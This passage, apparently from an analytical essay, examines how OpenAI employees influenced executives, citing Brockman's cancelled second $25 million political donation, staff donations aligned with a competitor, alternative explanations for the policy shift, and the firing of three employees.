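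OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give a second $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with the reversal. Brockman told employees that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He may have meant the staff's criticism, which would fit Lovely's account, but he could also have meant criticism from outside.

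Executives could learn what staff thought from political donations as well as from letters and Slack. In August, Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that donations by OpenAI workers had gone against their president's politics and matched a direct competitor's. Because a donation costs money, it is stronger evidence of commitment than a free signature, though employees who donate may not be typical of the staff.

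There are other explanations for OpenAI's change of policy. A company spokesperson told Curi that its positions depend on how quickly it sees its technology advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash against AI and trying to shape rules they now considered inevitable. These pressures grew alongside the researchers' protests, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

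The researchers' apparent successes also required relatively little of OpenAI. Brockman could cancel a donation without losing the company revenue, whereas Google would have given up a contract and risked angering the government. Staff may win more easily when the concession does the company little harm and the people asking are hard to replace. This inference is tentative because it rests on a few cases, and OpenAI's renegotiation with the Pentagon is a partial exception.

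On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Colleagues who agree with Curi may hesitate to sign the next letter, even if the company's explanation is true.
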